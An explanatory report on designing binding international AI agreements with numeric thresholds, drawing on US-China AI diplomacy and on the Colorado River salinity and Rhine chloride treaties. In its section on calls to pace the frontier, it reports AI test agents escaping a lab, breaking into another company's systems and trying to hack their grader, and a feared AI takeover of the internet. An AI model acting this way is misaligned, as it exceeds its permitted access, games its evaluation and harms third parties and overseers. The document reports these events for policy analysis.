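# Binding international AI agreements with numeric thresholds and jointly funded safety infrastructure

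## What is a binding AI agreement with a numeric threshold, and does one exist?

A binding AI agreement with a numeric threshold commits states under international law to keep some measurable part of AI development below a stated number, or to take on extra duties once a developer passes it. The quantity might be the computation used to train a single model, the number of specialised chips in one building, or a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several. Most of the evidence about how an AI limit might work therefore comes from older treaties in which states accepted numeric limits on other hazards, such as salt in rivers and nuclear missiles.

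### The parts of the design

This kind of agreement combines a numeric threshold, an agreed place to measure it, a way to check and enforce it, and jointly funded facilities. A hypothetical example shows how these parts work together.

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, agree that no company on their soil will train an AI model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros). This limit is the threshold. The governments count the operations at an agreed measurement point, the data centre that houses the chips. For verification, each country's inspectors may visit the other's data centres at two days' notice and read the activity logs. If they find a run above the threshold, the company's government must halt it, and the other government may stop selling chips until it does. Norland and Sudland also build a testing centre, where specialists check every model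 near the limit for faults before release. A facility like this, which reduces the harm or helps a party get back under the limit, is called remedial infrastructure. Norland pays 60 percent of the cost and Sudland pays 40 percent, a fixed split called the cost-sharing key.

The parts of the agreement depend on one another. If a Sudland company splits one training run between two data centres, each log records only half the operations and neither shows a breach, so the agreement also needs a rule for adding the logs together. The tipping point, the level at which models begin to cause serious harm, may be well above or below the agreed threshold of 10^27 operations, and nobody in either capital knows where it is.

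### Training compute and AI chips

The example counts arithmetic operations because training an AI model requires a very large number of them. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running text and other data through it and slightly adjusting the parameters each time to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a whole training run is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

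Developers do this work on AI chips, which perform many operations at once. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, while training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. Analysts usually convert mixed stocks of chips into equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, of which a training run might use 40 percent. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the limit in the example, and a million would need about 29 days.

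Training compute appeals to rule-makers because developers can estimate it before a run begins, and because very large runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Legislators in the European Union and California already use FLOP counts to decide which developers have safety duties. But compute is an indirect measure of danger, since better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer FLOP.

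### What makes an agreement binding

A numeric threshold binds states only once they consent to it as law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "protocol" or an exchange of letters can therefore be as binding as a "treaty" if the governments meant to create legal obligations. If they meant only to announce intentions, the result is a political commitment, even if they signed it at a formal ceremony.

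States often consent to a treaty in two stages. Ministers first sign the text, which commits their state to little more than not undermining it. The state later ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its obligations. Many constitutions give the legislature a say before ratification. An American president may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present approve it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on treaties and important agreements. A state that never consents is not bound, so an AI limit without the United States or China would not cover the most capable developers.

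American presidents can also avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by concluding an executive agreement, which is equally binding under international law. Most of the country's international commitments take this form. An executive agreement can rest on an act of Congress, a treaty already in force or the president's own constitutional powers. In 1973, for example, the United States and Mexico used their 1944 water treaty to set a limit on the salt in the Colorado River. The United States and China have no AI treaty to build on, so a first agreement would need a statute, the president's own powers or the Senate's consent. An agreement based on the president's powers alone is the quickest to make, but a successor can usually drop it just as quickly.

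### The Council of Europe convention

The one binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

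The convention's parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though each government judges that for itself. The text contains no FLOP count, chip count or other figure that triggers a duty. It does not cover national defence, and parties report to a conference instead of admitting inspectors. The convention is therefore evidence that governments will accept legal duties about AI, but not that they will accept a measurable limit on how far developers may go.

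### What the United States and China have agreed

China took no part in negotiating that convention. It has discussed AI risk directly with the United States, but with long gaps. The two countries' leaders authorised talks in 2023. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that when the delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, in Peru, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, produced a model called Mythos with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. In May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, the two presidents agreed to hold an intergovernmental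 dialogue on AI, as a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries used the September summit in Washington to establish the dialogue under the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", covering risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both and said it respected the American wording without adopting it.

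Neither element limits anything. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could still lead the two governments to their first shared threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought the likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic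 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold of that sort would require one government to notify the other, but it would not restrict AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a broader wish from Xi, who said that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. As Rediff (2026) reports them, neither account includes a number, a means of verification or any news of the incident channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls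 remained open. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

### Calls to "pace the frontier"

Pressure for something stronger has come largely from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,324 by the start of August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and broken into another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies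 are calling for a slowdown*.

The signatories say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools to slow everyone together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that this is not a call for a pause. The modest wording probably helps explain why so many people signed. In personal comments below the text, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world must coordinate to slow the race, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government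 joins in.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes possible tools for "pacing", which it defines as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability comes into being within a jurisdiction. Several of its proposed thresholds measure something other than FLOP. One option would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety work that they publish. Another would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The paper's preferred option is a ceiling on risk itself, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month as judged by outside assessors, though it concedes that such judgments are subjective. The paper calls its proposals tentative, and they are written for American law. According to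 the paper, the US government could impose pacing on its own companies today with little preparation. This is compatible with the letter, whose signatories want tools that work across borders.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in the July incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposes that:

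- every leading company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels for the international step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet talks of the 1970s that capped nuclear missiles. The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This objection is serious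 for a threshold on speed but weaker for one on chips, which are physical objects. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to measure the speed, but the early experience is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Such access will be harder to arrange between rival states than between an American company and evaluators it invited.

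In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay focuses on American legislation and repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not answer the harder question of whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

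### Why Washington and Beijing resist

Trump refuses on competitive grounds. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China by at least a year, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Earlier that month he had answered Amodei's essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that a country so far ahead has room for some caution. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has a separate objection that does not depend on the lead. He says dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position, though two governments checking each other might not be.

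Chinese officials speak in favour of AI governance in general terms, but their resistance to a limit concerns who would gain from it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese negotiators naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Amodei's essay gave them a new reason for suspicion because it pairs the slowdown with tighter controls on chip sales to China. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China's AI development and preserving American dominance. A state newspaper's editorial line is weaker evidence than a ministry's statement, but it agrees with what the American delegation heard in 2024. Chinese commentators surveyed by Asia Times (2026) add that further curbs will only push Chinese firms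 towards self-sufficiency.

People also disagree about whether China is in the race that a threshold would slow. Chinese companies have concentrated on using AI in manufacturing and other industries, and some conclude that the danger comes from American firms, which should therefore stop. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts this account and told the Los Angeles Times that China trails because it lacks computing power, not by design. If China has chosen another path, it would lose little by accepting a cap on very large training runs, but if it is short of chips and hopes to catch up, it would see the cap as making its second place permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal of that kind.

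## How did the United States and Mexico agree on a number for river salinity?

Since 1974 the United States has had a legal duty to limit how much saltier the Colorado River becomes between Imperial Dam, where American farmers take their last large share of the water, and Morelos Dam, where Mexico takes its share. The limit is 115 parts per million (ppm), plus or minus 30. One ppm is roughly a milligram of dissolved salt per litre of water. The two governments took twelve years to agree on this limit and have measured the river against it ever since.

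### The dispute over Wellton-Mohawk

The 1944 water treaty guarantees Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), but it has no rule on water quality. At first this hardly mattered, because the salinity of the water reaching Mexico was usually within about 100 ppm of the level at Imperial Dam. In 1961 the Wellton-Mohawk irrigation district in Arizona began pumping out the salty groundwater rising under its fields and discharging it into the river above Mexico's intake. This drainage contained about 6,000 ppm of salt, according to an account by Allen Kneese of the research institute Resources for the Future in its magazine, *Resources*. A series of dry years also left less fresh water to dilute the salt, and from 1963 the filling of the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam reduced the flow further. *Salinity Aspects of the Colorado River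 Agreement* (Dregne, 1975) puts the salinity at Morelos Dam at about 800 ppm in 1960 and 1,500 ppm in 1962. Salinity was far higher in some months, and Bulson's *Colorado River Salinity Problem* gives about 2,700 ppm for the end of 1961.

Farmers in Mexico's Mexicali Valley irrigate with this water. Salt that stays in the soil lowers their yields, and washing it out takes more water. Bulson cites estimates of the damage as high as $150 million over a few years. Friedkin (1990) writes in *International Problem with Mexico Over the Salinity of the Lower Colorado River* that American experts thought the effect was fairly small at the salinity levels of the early 1970s. Friedkin was the American commissioner who signed the 1973 agreement, so his account comes from one of the two negotiating sides.

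Mexico protested formally in November 1961. American officials answered that the treaty promised a quantity of water from any source, including drainage. Bulson thinks an international court would probably have sided with Mexico, because a tribunal had already held Canada responsible when fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington state. Neither government took the case to court.

### Two temporary agreements

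The United States and Mexico turned to the International Boundary and Water Commission, a joint body that administers the 1944 treaty. Its decisions, called Minutes, take effect once both governments approve them. Minute 218, *Recommendations on the Colorado River Salinity Problem* (1965), committed the United States to extend Wellton-Mohawk's drain past Morelos Dam at its own expense. Mexico could then choose which days the drainage would enter the river above the dam, where it counted as usable water, and which days it would enter below.

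By 1971 this would have brought the salinity down to 1,245 ppm. Dregne reports that Mexico believed its crops could tolerate at most 1,230 ppm, so it asked for the rest of the drainage to go past the dam too. Mexico got no replacement for that water, so it gave up between 40,000 and 75,000 acre-feet a year.

In June 1972, Mexican President Luis Echeverría asked President Richard Nixon for water as good as the water at Imperial Dam. His request led a month later to Minute 241, the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Recommendations to Improve Immediately the Quality of Colorado River Going to Mexico* (1972). The United States agreed to send 118,000 acre-feet of drainage water a year past Morelos Dam and replace it with better water. The Commission expected this to lower the salinity of the water delivered to Mexico by at least 100 ppm from its 1971 level.

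Both Minutes had an expiry date and a clause saying they would not weaken either country's legal position. The United States could therefore clean up the water without admitting that it was legally required to, and Mexico could accept a partial improvement without giving up its claim to a full one.

### The terms of Minute 242

Nixon appointed Herbert Brownell, a former attorney general, to find a permanent solution. Brownell advised against going to court, according to Friedkin, because the legal and technical experts disagreed so deeply that a ruling might take many years and satisfy neither side. After talks in the summer of 1973, the commissioners signed Minute 242, the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Permanent and Definitive Solution to the International Problem of the Salinity* (1973), on 30 August. Its main terms are:

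- The 1.36 million acre-feet that Mexico receives above Morelos Dam may exceed the average salinity at Imperial Dam by no more than 115 ppm, plus or minus 30, over a year.
- The other 140,000 acre-feet, which Mexico receives mostly at the land border near San Luis, must have "substantially the same" salinity as before.
- The United States pays for a concrete drain to carry the salty water to the Santa Clara Slough, near the Gulf of California.
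- Each country may pump at most 160,000 acre-feet of groundwater a year within five miles of the border near San Luis.
- Each country must consult the other before starting water projects near the border that might harm it.
- The United States helps Mexico pay to repair salt-damaged farmland in the Mexicali Valley.

The Minute sets no penalty for a breach and names no court or arbitrator. The United States has kept the river within the limit mainly by sending the drainage down the bypass drain, and has hardly used the desalting plant it built at Yuma for the purpose.

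The San Luis clause, the only one without a number, caused trouble. From late 1995, Mexico objected to salinity peaks in the water arriving at San Luis. Marin (2005), in *Colorado River Salinity Operations*, maintained that the United States was meeting its obligation because the water was less salty than the 1963 to 1972 average of about 1,540 ppm. The United States still agreed, as a courtesy, to swap up to 8,000 acre-feet of the saltiest water for better water in the four months that mattered most to Mexico. Under the groundwater clause, which has a numeric cap, Mexico pumped 159,560 acre-feet in 2016, only 440 below the limit.

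### Why the limit is a difference between two dams

The negotiators limited the increase in salinity between the two dams, rather than the salinity of the water reaching Mexico, because Mexico's main complaint was unequal treatment. In 1972 American farmers were taking water of about 850 ppm from Imperial Dam while the United States was offering Mexico water of about 1,140 ppm, and Friedkin reports that Mexico refused to accept the gap of 290 ppm. Dregne points out that farmers on the two sides of the border had similar soils and the same climate. The difference also measures the salt the United States adds to the river between the dams, most of which came from Wellton-Mohawk. If a drought or a new reservoir upstream makes the whole river saltier, both readings rise and the difference may stay the same.

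Domestic politics also gave the United States a reason to avoid a salinity ceiling at the border. The seven American states that share the river planned to use more of its water, which would leave less to dilute the salt, and a ceiling could have restricted those plans. Kneese records that Brownell assured the western states that the agreement contained no such restriction.

The United States had earlier proposed a limit based on "salt balance". Under this principle, *The Colorado River Salinity Problem with Mexico* (Brownell and Eaton, 1975) explains, an irrigation district returns as many tons of salt to the river as it takes out. The drainage is still saltier than the original water, because the crops use up much of the water and leave the salt. A district could therefore be in balance while its neighbour's fields got worse, and by 1972 Mexico no longer wanted to discuss the idea. The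 figure of 115 ppm lies between the 290 ppm that Mexico had rejected and the zero that Echeverría had asked for. According to *Brownell Task Force and the Mexican Salinity Problem* (DeMarsay, 1991), the Americans based it on how the river's salinity would probably have varied without Wellton-Mohawk's drainage. It is therefore an estimate of the river's earlier condition, not of the salinity at which crops begin to fail.

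This left Mexico with a serious risk, because the water at Imperial Dam could become saltier without any breach of the Minute. Forecasts in the early 1970s put the salinity there at 1,200 ppm by 1980 if nobody took action. Mexico would then have had to accept about 1,315 ppm under the Minute, more than the 1,230 ppm it thought its crops could tolerate. Kneese therefore expected the question of absolute levels to come back.

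So far the forecasts have been wrong. The annual average at Imperial Dam has not exceeded its 1974 level of 832 ppm, and in 2024 it was 720 ppm. One reason is a programme that Congress approved alongside the Minute to keep salt out of the river further upstream. McIntosh (2026), in *Colorado River Salinity Operations*, credits it with removing more than 1.2 million tons of salt a year. Minute 242 does not require the programme, which exists mainly to protect farmers and cities in the United States, but Mexico has also benefited from the cleaner water.

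A second risk comes from averaging over a whole year. A few very salty weeks in the growing season can harm a crop even if the annual average is well within the limit.

### How the two countries measure the salt

According to McIntosh, the American commissioner, the Commission's American section collects water at the border just above Morelos Dam, tests it, and gives samples to the Mexican section and to the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams on the river. At Imperial Dam, the Bureau collects the water and gives samples to both sections. Each country can therefore test the same water in its own laboratory.

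The routine test measures how well the water conducts electricity, since saltier water conducts better. Twice a month the Bureau also does a full chemical analysis, which gives a factor for converting conductivity into ppm of salt. If the Commission and the Bureau get conductivity readings that differ by more than 30 microsiemens, they have to take new samples.

The next step is to average the readings over the year, giving more weight to periods when more water flows. If V is the volume delivered in each period and S is its salinity, the average is:

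(V₁S₁ + V₂S₂ + …) ÷ (V₁ + V₂ + …)

Suppose 100,000 acre-feet arrive at 900 ppm and 300,000 acre-feet at 700 ppm. The simple average is 800 ppm, but the average weighted by volume is 750 ppm, which better reflects how much salt reaches the fields.

The American count for 2024 was 720 ppm at Imperial Dam and 859 ppm at the border. The official difference is 138 ppm rather than 139 because the report rounds every value to a whole number. That is 7 ppm below the American limit of 145 ppm (115 + 30). The Mexican count was 778 ppm at Imperial Dam and 903 ppm at the border. The difference of 125 ppm is 26 ppm below the Mexican limit of 151 ppm (121 + 30).

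The Minute has two limits because the two countries use different laboratory methods, and Mexico's usually give a higher salt reading for the same water. Having two limits meant that neither country had to accept that its measurements were wrong. In 2024 the Mexican reading was 5 percent higher at the border and 8 percent higher at Imperial Dam. The Mexican figure of 121 is 5 percent above the American 115, so the negotiators were probably allowing for a similar gap.

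Limiting the difference in salinity between the two dams also makes these disagreements smaller. The two counts for 2024 were 58 ppm apart at Imperial Dam and 44 ppm apart at the border, but only 13 ppm apart on the difference, because when a laboratory's readings are too high at both dams, most of the error cancels out in the subtraction. Under a fixed ceiling, the two governments could have disputed the full gap between their counts.

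The formula has changed since 1973, although the limit has not. Mexico may now leave part of its water in American reservoirs for later use or to help conserve the supply, and a 2017 Minute provides for counting that water as if Mexico had received it at Imperial Dam's salinity. Because this water counts as having no difference in salinity, it lowers the average difference. The calculation reverses when Mexico later takes stored water. In 2024 Mexico left about 171,000 acre-feet behind and took back about 39,000. Both governments approved the new formula. An agreement that fixes a number therefore also has to control who may change the formula.

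### Consent in a day, money in ten months

Both governments approved Minute 242 by exchanging diplomatic notes on the day the commissioners signed it, according to an editorial note in *Mexico-United States* (1973), which reprints the Minute in *International Legal Materials*. The US Senate did not vote on it. The Minute carried out an existing treaty, and representatives of the river states complained that this gave them no chance to review it. Dregne lists their objections, including the cost of running the desalting plant and the question of whose water would replace the drainage.

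The states still had influence, because the exchange of notes did not bring the salinity limit into effect. Under point 10 of the Minute, any duty that depended on American spending would begin only when the United States notified Mexico that Congress had authorised the money. Dregne gives an estimate of $115 million for the desalting plant, the drain and a new canal lining. The states supported the spending as part of a larger package that included the upstream salt controls, and federal taxpayers paid most of the cost. Congress passed the Colorado River Basin Salinity Control Act in June 1974, and the limit took effect on 25 June, six days before the Minute's deadline.

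Kneese suggests that the United States agreed to pay for works whose direct benefits were in Mexico because it wanted better relations with Latin America. Kneese also thinks that buying water rights from American users and sending the cleaner water to Mexico would have been far cheaper. But the river states were determined not to give up any water.

### Compliance since 1974

By the American count, the Colorado was more than 145 ppm saltier at the border than at Imperial Dam in only one year, 2019. The count has 51 annual results, from the second half of 1974, when the limit took effect, to 2024. However, floods account for much of the early compliance. In 1993 water from the flooded Gila River diluted the Colorado so much that it was 154 ppm less salty at the border than at Imperial Dam. From 1983 to 1987 the difference never rose above 46 ppm.

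The American count has been above 115 ppm in every year since 2000 except 2005, and it averaged about 137 ppm from 2015 to 2024. The United States has treated the top of the tolerance band as the limit and kept the count just below it, which the wording allows.

The Mexican count exceeded its own limit in at least three years. These years, together with 2019, are the known cases in which either count was too high:

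| Year | American count (limit 145 ppm) | Mexican count (limit 151 ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 123 | 152 |
| 2008 | 140 | 157 |
| 2019 | 149 | 140 |
| 2021 | 140 | 152 |

In each case the other country's count was within its limit, and the Minute doesn't say which count prevails. After the 2004 result, the two countries set up a team from the Commission, the Bureau of Reclamation and Mexico's National Water Commission to compare their methods. *A Report on Colorado River Salinity Operations* (Drusina, 2010) shows that the team was still active in 2008, when the Mexican count was 6 ppm over its limit and the two results were 17 ppm apart. The known excesses are so small that laboratory differences could account for all of them. The arrangement can therefore survive a marginal breach, but it has never been tested by a large or deliberate one.

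Nobody took water samples during the US government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, and Giner (2023) explains in *Colorado River Salinity Operations Under International Boundary and Water Commission Minute 242* that the calculation leaves out the flows from those days. The 2014 result is still provisional because Mexico asked for a different calculation after an experimental release of water that year. Public reports can also take years to appear. Giner's report on 2019 is dated April 2023, and McIntosh (2026), which gives the Mexican excess for 2021, is dated February 2026. Such delays do little harm on a river whose salinity changes slowly, but several generations of AI models could appear in the same time.

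### What an AI agreement could copy

A relative threshold could ease one political obstacle to an AI limit. Many in Beijing would see a flat cap on training compute as a way of keeping China in second place. A relative threshold could instead limit the largest training run in Norland, the leading country in the earlier example, to three times the compute of the largest run in Sudland. Sudland could keep increasing the size of its runs, and Norland would have to wait for Sudland to catch up whenever it reached the limit.

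The AI rule differs from the river agreement because its reference level would probably rise. American farmers drink and irrigate from the same river, so they had their own reasons to keep salinity low at Imperial Dam. Sudland would have strong reasons to train larger models, and each larger model would raise Norland's allowance. The rule would limit the lead but wouldn't stop both countries from moving towards the tipping point. It would also need an absolute ceiling, which Mexico lacked.

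A tolerance band would suit compute because outsiders have to estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and two careful estimates could easily differ by 20 percent. But if developers behave as the United States has since 2000, they will plan their runs for the top of the band. Negotiators who want to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP should set the upper edge of the band there and the nominal figure lower.

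The two governments could also accept two counts, with each government applying its own method and limit to the same records. That would avoid a long argument over whose method is right, but they should agree beforehand on what happens when only one count is too high. On the Colorado, the two countries have responded with more technical talks, which is reasonable for an excess of 1 ppm. For a training run that may be dangerous, the safer rule is to stop the run while experts compare the figures. Mexico can also test the water itself, because the water flows to its own dam. Sudland would lack that advantage, because a training run can begin and end inside one country, and the other country can make a second count only if it gets access to the records.

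## How did the Rhine states share the cost of keeping salt out of the river?

In 1972 four countries on the Rhine agreed to share the cost of keeping salt from French mines out of the river. Germany and France would each pay 30 percent, Switzerland 6 percent, and the Netherlands, which suffered most from the salt, 34 percent. On the Colorado River, by contrast, the polluting country paid for its own drain and desalting plant. The Rhine states kept the same percentages in a 1976 convention and a 1991 protocol, but they argued for years over where to put the salt and then over how to calculate the bill.

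### French mines and Dutch water

The salt came from the Mines Domaniales de Potasse d'Alsace, a French state company that mined potash for fertiliser near Mulhouse. According to Dieperink (2010), in *International water negotiations under asymmetry*, only about 27 percent of the rock was potassium chloride, which the company could sell. Another 59 percent was sodium chloride, or common salt. The company first piled this waste beside the mines, where it contaminated the groundwater. After 1931, the company sent it down canals into the Rhine.

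The Netherlands draws about 65 percent of its fresh water from the Rhine. Chloride spoils the taste of drinking water at 200 to 300 milligrams per litre (mg/l) and corrodes pipes, and it can harm greenhouse vegetables above 50 mg/l. (One mg/l is roughly one ppm. The Rhine figures count only chloride, not all dissolved salt.) In the spring of 1972, the tap water in Rotterdam and Dordrecht tasted so bad that people bought bottled water from Norway.

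The mines were the largest single source of the chloride. In 1960 a joint study traced the average load at the Dutch border, 265 kilograms of chloride per second (kg/s), to its sources. The mines added 85 kg/s, French and German soda factories 55, coal mines in Germany's Ruhr region 45, and households and natural salt the remaining 80. One kg/s is about 31,500 tonnes a year.

The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR), a joint body that can decide only by unanimous vote, carried out the study. The Dutch wanted the commission's members to freeze the salt load at its 1954 level of 225 kg/s. France and Germany refused, arguing that the Dutch had a salt problem because they lived in a low delta with brackish groundwater.

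The commission then concentrated on the Alsatian mines. Their waste was solid and lay in one place, so it was easier to keep out of the river than salt already dissolved in sewage or mine drainage. Under the polluter-pays principle, the mines would have covered the cost. But France could go on dumping for free if the talks failed, and the mines reportedly could not afford to pay alone. The Dutch therefore offered to contribute.

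Dieperink explains each country's share of the cost by both how much it polluted and how much it wanted the salt reduced. Germany hoped that paying would keep the Dutch from complaining about German discharges. Switzerland added little salt and paid mainly to show solidarity with the countries downstream.

### The 1976 convention

The ministers who agreed the key in 1972 expected to keep 60 kg/s out of the river for 100 million francs, by piling the salt on land. France then examined one site after another, and the estimates rose to about five times that sum. In 1975 it proposed a cheaper method, which was to dissolve the waste and inject the brine deep underground. The other countries accepted, and in December 1976 they signed the *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine against Pollution by Chlorides*. Its main terms were:

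- France would cut discharges by at least 60 kg/s, as an annual average.
- The first 20 kg/s would come from injecting brine under Alsace for ten years.
- The other 40 kg/s would follow before 1980, by injection or another method, once the parties had agreed on the technique and the money.
- Every country would prevent an increase in its own discharges.
- The first stage would cost 132 million francs.

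Under the key, Germany owed 39.6 million francs, the Netherlands 44.9 million and Switzerland 7.9 million, which left 39.6 million for France. The three foreign contributions were lump sums, so France carried the risk of an overrun. It had tried to make its partners liable for extra costs, but they had refused. But the convention let France include unforeseen expenses in the financing plan for the second stage, and the parties agreed to discuss a contribution to France if the injection caused damage that the builders or others did not fully pay for.

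The convention's preamble gave 200 mg/l of chloride at the German-Dutch border as a desired level, but the binding number was a cut in one polluter's discharge. The cost of that cut was easier to estimate than the cost of meeting a limit at the border, where the concentration also depended on the weather and on every other source of salt upstream.

### Why the convention waited until 1985

The convention could take effect only after every signatory had ratified it. The Dutch, German and Swiss parliaments approved it within two years, and the three countries paid their shares early to hurry France along. In Alsace, local authorities and environmental groups feared that the brine would leak into their groundwater. The technical annex in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution from chlorides* (1985) gives the injection layer as limestone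 1,500 to 2,000 metres down, which is far below any drinking-water well. But the region had reason to distrust the mines, because their waste had already polluted the aquifer of the upper Rhine valley, as Rinaudo (2003) describes in *Economic assessment of groundwater protection*. Alsatians also resented the unemployment, motorways and nuclear plants they already lived with.

In December 1979 the French government decided not to put the convention to parliament because it expected to lose the vote. The Dutch recalled their ambassador from Paris. Mühlenhöver, in *Social Movements and the Transborder Chloride Pollution of the Rhine River*, blames the crisis on two national protest movements, a Dutch one against the salt and a French one against the injections. Both described their cause as protecting the environment. The Dutch and the Germans left their money with the French treasury to show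 that they still expected the work to be done, while Switzerland took its payment back in 1981.

A panel of four experts ended the deadlock. The Alsatian authorities chose two of them, and the French and German governments proposed the others. The panel concluded that injection was possible and that a site near Reiningue was probably the safest. The French parliament then ratified the convention, which took effect on 5 July 1985.

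The injection plan failed within a year. In February 1986 engineers stopped drilling at Reiningue because the rock could not absorb enough brine, and protesters occupied the alternative site at Chalampé. From January 1987 the ICPR's members let France meet the first target by having the mines store 15 kg/s on their own land and by counting another 5 kg/s from a factory that had closed. ICPR's *The Chlorides Convention* records the first phase as implemented, although a quarter of the cut came from the closure and none came from the injection required by the convention.

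### The growers' lawsuit

In 1974 three Dutch growers, with help from the environmental group Stichting Reinwater, asked the district court in Rotterdam to declare the mines' discharges unlawful under Dutch civil law and to make the company pay for the damage. The case lasted more than ten years. By 1988 the growers had won favourable rulings in the Netherlands, and according to Dieperink, Dutch water companies that had sued in France were also thought likely to win.

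The Dutch government had ruled out going to court itself, because it was unsure of winning and did not want to damage relations with France. The growers could take that risk without involving the government. After they won, the mines might have to pay for dumping even if the convention failed, so the Dutch negotiators no longer had to accept a bad deal.

In October 1988, the Dutch minister rejected a French plan for the remaining 40 kg/s of salt. France proposed to pile the salt on land until 1998 and then release it gradually into the Rhine. The plan would have cost 816.3 million francs, including a Dutch share of about 278 million. The minister objected that the storage was only temporary and that the money would do more good against toxic chemicals. Growers had also become less dependent on the river by using rainwater and planting hardier crops.

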